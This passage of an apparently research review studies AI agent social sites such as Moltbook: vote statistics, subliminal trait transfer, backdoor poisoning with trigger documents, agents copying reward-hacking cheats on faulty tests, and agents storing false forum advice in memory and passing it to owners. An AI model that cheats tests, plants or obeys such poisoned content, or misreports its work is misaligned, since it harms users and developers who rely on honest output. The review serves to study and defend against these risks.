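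Xu and colleagues compared this method with three other defenses on three sets of questions and three language models. Their main measure is the share of manipulated visibility that the defense removed plus the percentage change in the writers' visibility from its original level. On this measure, the new method beat the best alternative by 12.1 percentage points on average. Direct ratings of quality improved much less. On shopping questions, the rewritten pages averaged 0.760, compared with 0.741 for the best alternative, and the final answers averaged 0.520, compared with 0.515. A language model gave these ratings, so the evidence that users would notice a difference is weak.

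The reward led the writers to give more explanations, sources and verifiable details, whereas without it their rewriting shifted over the rounds toward sounding authoritative and hiding the attempt to win citations. The method still beat the warnings by a wide margin when the researchers told the writers exactly how it worked, since the easiest way to earn the credit was to make supported facts more prominent.

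But the reward alone was not enough. When the researchers removed the suspicion score, the writers kept manipulating while they collected credit, and the overall result was worse than with no defense. The choice of evidence also mattered. In another test, writers created a second page that supported their invented claims, and the system missed many of the inventions when it checked claims against that page instead of the original. An agent could do the same on a forum by linking to its own test results or asking a second agent to confirm them.

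The method would need a different source of evidence on an agent site. It checks a rewrite against an earlier version of the same page, but most posts have no earlier version and so would earn no credit. Even when an earlier version exists, a rewrite could earn credit for repeating a false claim from it. For a post about a working fix, a language model could instead compare each claim with the owner's logs, provided the agent can't edit them.

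## Observation: what votes measure on agent sites

Moltbook publishes vote totals for its posts, so researchers can study the votes before anyone uses them as a training reward. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3.2 million upvotes on the 1.3 million posts in their 40-day collection, an average of 2.4 per post. The most popular post had 7,858 upvotes, and 53.9% of posts had none.

Agents almost never downvoted. Posts received 19,340 downvotes, equal to 0.6% of their upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. Comments received few votes of either kind, and 97.3% had no upvotes. Even the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious text, as labeled by an automatic classifier, received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

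A reward model would have trouble learning from these counts. If a developer paired posts at random, then in about 29% of the pairs neither post would have an upvote. Because downvotes are rare, a post that many agents read and disliked looks the same as one that nobody saw.

Spam may account for many of the posts without votes. Minting commands, short lines of code that claim units of a cryptocurrency, made up 64.1% of posts in m/general, the largest submolt, or about 41% of all posts on the site. If none of these commands received an upvote, only 22% of the other posts went without one. A developer who removed the commands first might find votes much less sparse.

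### Length, comments and karma

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes on Moltbook carry no information about quality, partly because a post's length hardly predicts its upvotes. The correlation is 0.063, so word count accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. But length is a poor proxy for quality, since a six-line fix that works can be more useful than a long essay. If good and bad posts were equally long on average, the correlation would be near zero even if voters recognized quality perfectly.

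Despite the low correlation, only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got any reaction, compared with 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words. Minting commands probably explain part of this difference. A reward model trained on unfiltered pairs could still learn to favor longer posts, even though length is a weak predictor of which posts become very popular.

The number of comments predicts upvotes better, with a correlation of 0.317. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to visibility, since early upvotes move a post up the feed. That is plausible, but posts that agents find interesting would also attract both comments and upvotes. Separating the two explanations would require showing posts to agents at random.

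The same researchers found a correlation between comments and upvotes, which contradicts their claim elsewhere that the two are completely decoupled. But the two can diverge widely. One post had 99,463 comments by the site's count, but only two upvotes.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured how upvotes relate to comments on Moltbook over eight months and compared the result with Reddit. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, while on Reddit the exponent is about 1. A Moltbook post with 100 times as many comments as another therefore has about 38 times as many upvotes on average, compared with about 100 times on Reddit. The exponent stayed below 1 when they accounted for downvotes, the age of the post and the author's standing. They don't know the cause, but the heartbeat file may have contributed, because it did not include upvoting as a step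 until March.

A developer looking for "rich discussion" would get a different ranking from comments than from votes, and neither measures the depth of a conversation. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had only three levels, and it hardly grew as the number of comments increased. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never commented on their own posts.

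An account's karma would be an even worse basis for a reward than votes on posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how concentrated karma is using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has it all. They report 0.966 in one place and 0.935 in another, so the exact value is uncertain, but either would mean that a small share of accounts holds most of the karma.

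Some of this karma cannot have come from upvotes on posts. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had published four posts. If each had received as many upvotes as the site's most popular post, they would have earned about 31,000 in total. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports karma values of up to 14.6 million, more than three times the total upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on posts and comments.

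### Judged quality and upvotes

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, compared votes with a more direct measure of quality. They had built a system in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they deal with. They tested its rating method on Moltbook by having a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on a scale from 0 to 1.

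The agents' average ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with their upvotes and 0.02 with their karma. Median karma was 117 for agents rated below 0.35 and 116 for agents rated 0.65 or higher. A few accounts with enormous karma can distort a correlation but not this comparison of medians.

Three comments are a small sample of an agent's work, but this can't explain the weak correlation. Even if half of the variation in average ratings were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.03 to about 0.04. A bigger problem is that the judge read comments, while posts earned nearly four-fifths of the upvotes in the collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that wrote excellent posts and careless comments could deserve both its many upvotes and its low rating.

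The judge was also a model, so its ratings are not an external check. Chard and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet, re-rate 3,306 of the comments. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.85, so they don't depend much on one model's quirks. But both models could share a bias toward well-organized text, and neither tested whether the advice in a comment worked.

Still, the result is informative because language models produced both the ratings and most of the votes. A model that was given written criteria and had to justify its scores gave low ratings to comments with weak reasoning, little effort or self-promotion, but the votes did not reflect these differences. A developer could therefore get a more consistent reward by replacing the votes with such a model's ratings, but this would be a form of self-verification.

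### Predicting votes from weaker accounts

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) tested how the mix of accounts affects a model that predicts upvotes. They used a click model, a standard tool for search engines, with upvotes in place of clicks. A click model separates the chance that a user notices an item at a given position from the chance that the item appeals to the user.

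The researchers scored 46,872 agents on five account features. A verified email address and a confirmed owner each counted for 25% of the score, karma for 20%, and the ratios of followers to accounts followed and of comments to posts for 15% each. They called the top 40% high-validation agents and the bottom 40% low-validation agents. They then trained the click model on data from high-validation agents and gradually replaced that data with data from low-validation agents.

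The researchers measured prediction quality by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random item with an upvote above a random item without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586 when low-validation agents made up half of the training data. The researchers describe this as an 8.5% drop, but the model's advantage over guessing fell by 39%, from 0.140 to 0.086.

This suggests that a developer could get more predictable votes by choosing accounts carefully. It does not show that those votes are better, since a group that always upvoted confident claims would also be easy to predict. The groups also depended partly on the outcome, because karma helped define them and comes mainly from upvotes.

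The same data could be used to measure how much of a post's score is unrelated to its text, because 32.9% of the posts had the same title and body as another post. If identical posts from the same day received very different scores, the cause would have to be exposure, the author's reputation or luck. This comparison would be a natural experiment similar to Music Lab, in which the same songs had different histories.

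### Who writes and who votes

People may be behind much of what looks like agent activity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish agents that post on their own schedule from those whose owners tell them when to post. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give a ratio of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

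Of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in the first two weeks, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The other 82% of all agents had fewer posts and could not be classified.

The figure for human influence is probably too high. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only occasionally also has irregular gaps between posts. If it posts at random on one visit in ten, its expected score is about 0.95, close to the threshold for human influence. A security breach also took the site offline in the first week, for 44 hours by Li's count. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours would score 1.6, unless the calculation excluded the interruption.

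Li's main evidence for the method comes from that interruption, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first. Li compares this with 36.9% of all agents, but the paper's revised figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller. Li also attributes a high share of autonomous agents in the days after the restart to their returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

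The results also changed when Li added data. In the 7 February version, Li classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and found that owners' profiles and promotional wording matched the timing. Five days later, using more than twice as many posts and a stricter minimum for each agent, Li found no significant association between timing and either of them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of scripts working through batches rather than people typing instructions. They found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study, but these agents typically acted again within four minutes, and often within a second. Irregular timing can apparently have several causes, and *Behind the Prompt* argues more generally that no public data can settle whether a person directed a single post, because an owner can always give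 private instructions that would produce the same text at the same time.

This uncertainty matters because human steering makes the loop less closed. If owners choose the topics, some of the posts, and perhaps the votes, contain information that no model supplied. Li traced six themes that made Moltbook famous and found signs of human involvement in four, including a joke religion called Crustafarianism. In the revised data, posts by human-influenced agents drew more comments than posts by autonomous agents (24.3 against 14.7), but the earlier version showed a small difference in the other direction. A model trained on popular posts might partly learn what people find entertaining.

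A few accounts can also dominate the reactions. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. These made up about 32% of the comments collected by early February. When two of the four commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. They mostly chose new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so a reward based on comments would have favored whichever posts their scripts reached that day. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%.

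Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, say that Moltbook has no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled just one agent each. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. The security firm Wiz examined Moltbook's exposed database and found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Many of those agents never posted, so the average number of active agents per person could be much lower.

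None of these studies identifies who cast each vote. Researchers have had to infer what voters are like from the agents that post and comment, but the voters may be a different group. Moltbook's operator could check this in its records.

### How instructions change the votes

Moltbook's skill file listed suggested topics for agents' posts, such as something they had helped their human with or a tricky problem they wanted advice on. Li found that posts matching these suggestions averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. If the suggestions caused the difference, a reward built from votes would partly teach a model to write about the topics the site suggests.

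Timing probably explains some of the difference. In Li's earlier data, which ended a few days sooner, posts that did not match the suggestions averaged 17.5 upvotes, so votes per post were falling quickly as the site grew. Matching posts were more common in the early data (3.1%) than among the posts added later (about 2%), so a larger share of them date from a period when posts generally got more votes. Matching posts were also less promotional. A fair comparison would pair posts from the same hour and submolt and exclude advertising.

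Edits to the instruction files also make reactions from different weeks hard to compare. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% within a week after the operators shortened the interval between visits on 5 February. Agents visited more often, but the number of new posts grew faster than the number of comments. A post that would probably have attracted a comment on 4 February could easily get none a week later, even if it was just as good.

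The mix of posts competing for votes changed too. On 14 February, a new rule against cryptocurrency promotion in m/general cut the number of such posts there by 83%. On 25 February, the operators introduced a math puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became public, and relaxed the rules on following other agents. Over the next week, daily posts rose by 160%, and the share of cryptocurrency posts in m/general rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. A reward model trained on raw votes from before and after 25 February would compare posts that had faced very different competition.

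Around 1 March, the operators added an instruction for agents to upvote every post or comment they genuinely enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues see as a sign that agents followed the instruction. The evidence for this is weak, because the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9% and the researchers had only four days of data after the change.

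### Whether agents adapt to votes

Researchers disagree about whether votes already change what agents write. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* concludes that agents ignore feedback, while Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards. Brach and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, go further and say that agents shift their content toward upvoted patterns. The first two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less directly than their conclusions do.

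| | *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 290,251 posts, to 8 February | About 1 million posts, to 28 February |
| Agents tested | Those with enough posts for two groups of ten | 9,214 with a description of at least 50 characters and three or more posts |
| Posts compared | Ten posts with the next ten | All posts before an agent's most upvoted post with all posts after it |
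| Measure | Movement toward high-scoring posts and away from low-scoring ones | Similarity to the agent's description of itself |
| Baseline | The same posts with shuffled scores | None |
| Result | No clear difference from the baseline | Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256 |

The first study compared an agent's next ten posts with the best three and worst three of its previous ten, representing the meaning of each group as a point in space. If the distance to the best group falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and the distance to the worst rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the agent's net progress is 0.05 + 0.02, or 0.07. Net progress was centered on zero for both meaning and wording.

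Shuffling the scores makes this a fairly strong test, because it removes any connection to votes while keeping other changes over time. But the test could miss a small effect, because many posts have few or no upvotes and the best three may differ from the worst three only by luck. The test also covers only agents that posted often in the site's first 12 days.

Feng and colleagues found that 71.0% of agents wrote posts less like their own descriptions after their most upvoted post. The test doesn't measure whether their posts also became more like the content that earned votes.

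Their posts also drifted from their descriptions for reasons that may be unrelated to votes. In a separate test of agents active for at least a week, Feng and colleagues found that the average similarity between posts and descriptions fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Minting is another likely cause. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 minting commands, which made up 96% of that day's posts. If an agent started minting after its most popular post, its later posts would have matched its description less closely regardless of its votes.

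Feng and colleagues also report that agents with the highest karma made, on average, about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for agents with a karma of around five. Chance alone would produce part of this pattern. If the most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected share after it is (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten. Agents with low karma probably had fewer posts, so their share would be lower even if votes had no effect.

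The fall in votes per post can push the average above 50%, though chance can't. If early posts earned more votes because there were fewer posts to vote on, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to be an early one, and most of the agent's other posts would come after it. The result is therefore weak evidence that votes made agents post more.

Many agents may not have known how their posts had done, because the heartbeat file had no instruction to check activity on their own posts until around 1 March, after both studies' data end. A better test would add upvotes to randomly chosen posts, as Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did with comments on a human site, and then compare what the agents wrote next. It would also need to record whether each agent had seen the votes.

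### Later months and other sites

Most of these measurements come from Moltbook's first six weeks, which were unusual. In De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's data, which run up to 6 October, weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. By the end, agents were publishing about 10,000 posts a day, and only a few tens of new agents were becoming active. A developer who trained on the whole archive would learn largely from agents that had since left.

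Most posts stopped receiving comments within hours, while a few stayed active for days. This distribution looked much the same for posts from each month between February and August, and it resembles activity on human platforms. It is a poor test of quality, because a site can have human-like patterns of attention whether or not its popular posts are useful.

Other agent sites may differ from Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that Chirper.ai, an older network with about 65,000 agents, gave its agents no memory of their own. They would have had fewer ways to learn from votes than agents that keep logs. A site with view counts, frequent downvotes or votes limited to agents that had tested a post could produce much more informative scores than Moltbook does.

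None of these datasets follows a model that a developer trained on the site's votes and then released there. They describe the votes such a developer would start with, not how the votes would change afterward. Outsiders might not notice such a release, because only 1.5% of agents name their language model in their profiles. To measure the effect of a new model, researchers would need to know which agents had switched to it and when.

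## Experiments on how behaviour passes from model to model

For the loop to close, behaviour has to pass from the site into a new model's weights, and then from that model to the agents it meets on the site. Researchers have tested each step separately.

### Training on Moltbook posts

Brach and colleagues ran the most direct test of the first step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the titles and text of the Moltbook posts they had collected. They used LoRA, which uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tried three strengths of training, from one pass over the posts to three passes with four times as many added weights. As a control, they repeated the training at each strength on an equally large sample of Reddit posts.

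The researchers measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They also had another language model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 100 for alignment with human values. Before the extra training, the model scored 36.6% on TruthfulQA and 93.1 ± 3.7 on alignment.

| Training strength | TruthfulQA, Moltbook | TruthfulQA, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
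|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Training on Moltbook's agent-written posts lowered the score from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on Reddit posts, the control, lowered it by about 15 points, so most of the drop probably comes from training a chatbot on raw forum posts, whoever wrote them. The remaining gap of 2.7 points is about 22 of the test's 817 questions, and at the lowest strength the Reddit model did worse than the Moltbook model. The control does not show that Moltbook posts are harmless or that both sets of posts teach the same errors.

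The alignment scores are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but the Moltbook model's score fell at medium strength and was back near its original level at high strength. Even the drop at medium strength may be noise, because the margins of error are so wide.

The training did not use votes, so a post with a thousand upvotes counted the same as one with none. The researchers also did little to select good posts. Their spam filter removed only 46 of 2.7 million pieces of text, even though cryptocurrency minting was one of the main topics.

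### Traits in unrelated text

A model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

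The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on paraphrases by a teacher model that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when the text was unrelated to dolphins. The increase was 18.1 points when the text contradicted the teacher's preference. A developer could therefore remove every post on a topic and still pass on the writers' attitude to it.

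In the original experiments, traits passed only between models that shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Evidence on other pairs is mixed, and at least one later study reports transfer between different architectures. Subliminal learning is therefore probably a bigger concern in a private copy of a site, where a developer trains on its own models' text, than on Moltbook, where agents run on models from many companies.

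The effect is also fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after LoRA training with a moderate number of added weights. The effect was much weaker with far more or far fewer added weights, and disappeared when training changed all of the model's weights. The rate also fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instruction ("You are Qwen…") that the model had seen during training. The full-weight result is reassuring about training runs that update every weight. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

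*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its size depends on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, did not show it at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favorite color can also make students more likely to choose related colors, which a developer who tested only for the teacher's own trait could miss.

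### Traits in scores

If votes become the reward, the voters' traits might reach the model even though it never trains on anything they wrote. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) is the closest test of this. Small student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, modified to prefer one animal. Kim and Choi then compared students whose judges preferred different animals.

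In 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and list type, the student shifted toward its judge's animal by a statistically significant amount. A typical shift changed the relative odds of the two animals by only about 7%, and the animals that students named hardly changed. The results for undesirable traits are more worrying. When the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those traits appeared in the students' answers.

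Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. Their judges also gave every list a precise score, which contains much more information than an upvote. A large site might have enough votes to make up for the difference, but nobody has tested that.

### Whether traits grow over several rounds

A small effect in one round could fade or grow in later ones. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model trained only on number lists generated by its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the original teacher mentioned owls every time, the first student 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%.

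Without the standing instruction from training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction on every test question. Adding this shift to an untreated model made that model mention owls. A developer who looked only at answers could therefore wrongly conclude that a trait was gone. The evidence comes from three chains of models, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because the teachers produced unusually large amounts of usable data.

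In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about people and superstitious optimism. They trained models on text from their predecessors that openly showed the trait. When the models simply imitated this text, traits usually faded or stayed level. In tests with free-form documents, traits clearly grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

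Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the model learned to prefer the latest model's answers over the original's, much as it would if voters always favored a site's newest style. Superstitious optimism grew reliably when each round continued from the previous round's weights, becoming extreme in some runs. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

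This is the closest published experiment to repeated training on votes, but the researchers decided in advance that the newer answer would always win, so nobody voted. On a real site, voters might tire of a style and stop its growth. The experiment does suggest the precaution of restarting from the original weights in every round instead of continuing from the latest model.

### Planted documents

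An attacker can change a model's behaviour with a few hundred documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 documents were not enough.

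The number of planted documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

On Moltbook, 250 posts is a small number. The most active accounts in the collection by Brach and colleagues published up to about 5,000 in 12 days. If a developer trained only on popular posts, an attacker would also need votes for the planted ones, which would be easier to get with many accounts.

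The result applies to a narrow response to a rare phrase. Changing a model's general opinions or habits would probably take far more planted text, because the rest of the training data also shapes them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack, which had made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, nor did they test planted votes in reinforcement learning.

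### Copying from other agents

Once a new model is on a site, it can influence other agents without changing their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how cheating spreads this way. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid recorded each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed to report a faulty test and not to write code aimed at it. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

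Seven percent of agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which a program marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the 94% rate does not apply to models in general. GPT-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How far a cheat spreads on an agent site would therefore depend heavily on which models the agents use.

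Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents what a site rewards might have a similar effect.

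Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that replaced the automatic check rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. One likely reason is that the record showed them code that passed the test, and no honest solution could pass it. Agents could learn a trick from a heavily downvoted post in the same way.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors without any labels. One agent in each network was told to cheat every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended strongly on the task.

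These experiments show that exposure can change what agents do within a task, but no model's weights changed. Vaid notes that it is still unknown whether an accepted cheat has lasting effects after it enters a training set.

### Conventions and committed minorities

A returning model could also change a site's habits by not adapting to them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how groups of agents form a shared convention. In each turn, two agents picked a letter from the same list without seeing each other's choice. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents had a record of their last five turns but were not told that they belonged to a group. With all four models tested, groups of 24 eventually settled on one letter.

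The groups favored certain letters even when individual agents did not. With a choice of Q or M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically no different from chance. By its third turn, it picked M about 56% of the time, because it reacted differently to failures with Q than to failures with M. As M became more common, picking it led to more matches, which made it more common still. A developer who tested one agent on its own would have missed this preference.

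The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter from the rest of an established group. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. A new model with a persistent style could therefore have a large influence in one community and very little in another.

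Barrie and Törnberg objected that models may recognize such games from their training data and reproduce the expected outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that models, when asked, answered that they were playing with one partner and that the best strategy was to repeat the first successful letter. If every agent had done that, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. This is a good argument against a memorized script, though it does not rule out all influence from training data.

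The result is hard to apply to Moltbook mainly because these agents earned points for matching one another, and the letters had no meaning. Agents on a site would need some reason to adopt a new model's style. Votes could provide one, but it is unclear whether Moltbook's agents respond to them.

### What stays in memory

An agent influences other agents for longer if they save what it wrote. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*. They built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, where OpenClaw agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read posts with false advice, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security hole. OpenClaw handled the agents' background visits to MissClaw in the same session as the owner's conversations, so an agent could pass the advice on to an owner who had never seen the post.

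When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, agents with a bold character followed the advice in 61% of tests, compared with 17% for agents with a skeptical character. Removing the unanimous comments reduced the effect more than removing the author's moderator status.

Agents saved none of the advice for later sessions unless their owner had asked them to save something. They saved it 27% of the time after a casual hint to write down anything interesting, and 91% of the time after an explicit request to store useful findings. After the explicit request, agents followed the advice in 76% of tests in a new session, or 42% if they could search the web. The saved notes don't reliably record where a claim came from, so a forum post can later look like the agent's own knowledge.

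These figures are for the late January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove some background messages from the session, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it would not solve the problem, because background visits and conversations would still share a session.

Notes may pass on facts better than habits. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

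### What limits the spread

A warning works best before a site has rewarded the behavior. In one of Vaid's tests, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat, but only 18 of 84 cheated if an honest teammate had posted a warning in the chat. In another, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, and 82% cheated when it was already marked as accepted in the record. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

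Moltbook's agents sometimes warn one another. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that 18.4% of posts contained instructions, and that these posts drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts. But Manik and Wang identified instructions by keywords as common as "use" and "should", and they had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions or the warnings.

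Labels describing a text's source or status have had mixed results. For GPT-4.1, a header marking the shared record as for information only reduced cheating from 86% to 80%, while a note that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. The same note reduced cheating by gpt-5.6-luna only from 95% to 81%. Naming the source also did not make agents much more careful. They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it was labelled as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when the same code was labelled as their own earlier attempt.

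Filters on training text have a different weakness, since subliminal learning still occurs after everything related to the trait is removed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that existing countermeasures require knowing which trait to look for. One method, consensus decoding, combines several datasets for the same task to keep a trait from showing in the model's answers. It works only if a minority of the datasets carry the trait, and it does not stop a model from learning the trait from any one of them.

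*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests, as a possible but untested defense, recording which model produced each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The records could also show a developer which texts came from a relative of the model it is training. This would be hard to do on Moltbook, because few agents name their model and owners can switch models without changing accounts. In a private copy, the developer would know the source of every post.

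### The missing experiment

A test of the full loop would train a model on a site's scores, return it to the site, retrain on the new scores and repeat, with control sites for comparison. MissClaw shows that building the site is feasible, since it reproduces Moltbook's posts, comments and votes and can start every run from the same state. Researchers could create 25 identical copies, fill them with agents on one open-weight model, and assign five copies to each of these conditions:

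| Condition | Who writes | Who votes | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Latest model | Latest model | The site's votes |
| Original voters | Latest model | Original model | The site's votes |
| No return | Original model | Original model | The site's votes |
| Shuffled votes | Latest model | Latest model | Votes randomly reassigned among posts |
| No training | Original model | Original model | Nothing |

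In each round, the agents would post and vote over a fixed number of visits. The researchers would then train the next model and install it wherever the condition requires. Five copies of each condition are necessary because, as Music Lab showed, chance can produce different winners from identical starting points.

The main measurements should not depend on votes. Researchers could run hidden tests on the posted fixes, count invented results, and check which topics have disappeared since the first round. They would do this for new posts by the latest model, including in the condition where it never joins the site.

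Suppose that after ten rounds, 13% of posts contain an invented result in the full loop, 9% with the original voters, 7% with no return, 6% with shuffled votes and 5% with no training. Retraining the voters would then account for four points (13% versus 9%), and letting the new model write on the site would account for another two (9% versus 7%). Retraining on the site's text when the votes contain no information would add only one point (6% versus 5%).

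The number of rounds matters because a dangerous trend could start small. If the share of posts with invented results began at 5% and grew by a tenth each round, it would be 5.5% after one round, a rise too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 1,000 posts. After ten rounds it would be 13%, which would be easy to detect.

The researchers could measure the new model's influence on others by placing a few agents from another company on every site and never retraining them. If these agents also began to invent results in the full loop, the behavior would have spread through what they read. Deleting their memory files and testing them away from the site would show whether the change depended on saved notes or on the posts they were reading.

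A second version could compare restarting training from the original weights each round with continuing from the latest weights, since Roe and colleagues found that whether traits grew depended on this choice. A third could run 10%, 50% or all of the agents on the new model to test how much outside variety is needed to keep the loop stable.

Meta could try something similar on Moltbook by training on votes from some submolts and not others. The comparison would be weaker because agents read and post across submolts, so they would carry the new model's influence into the control submolts.
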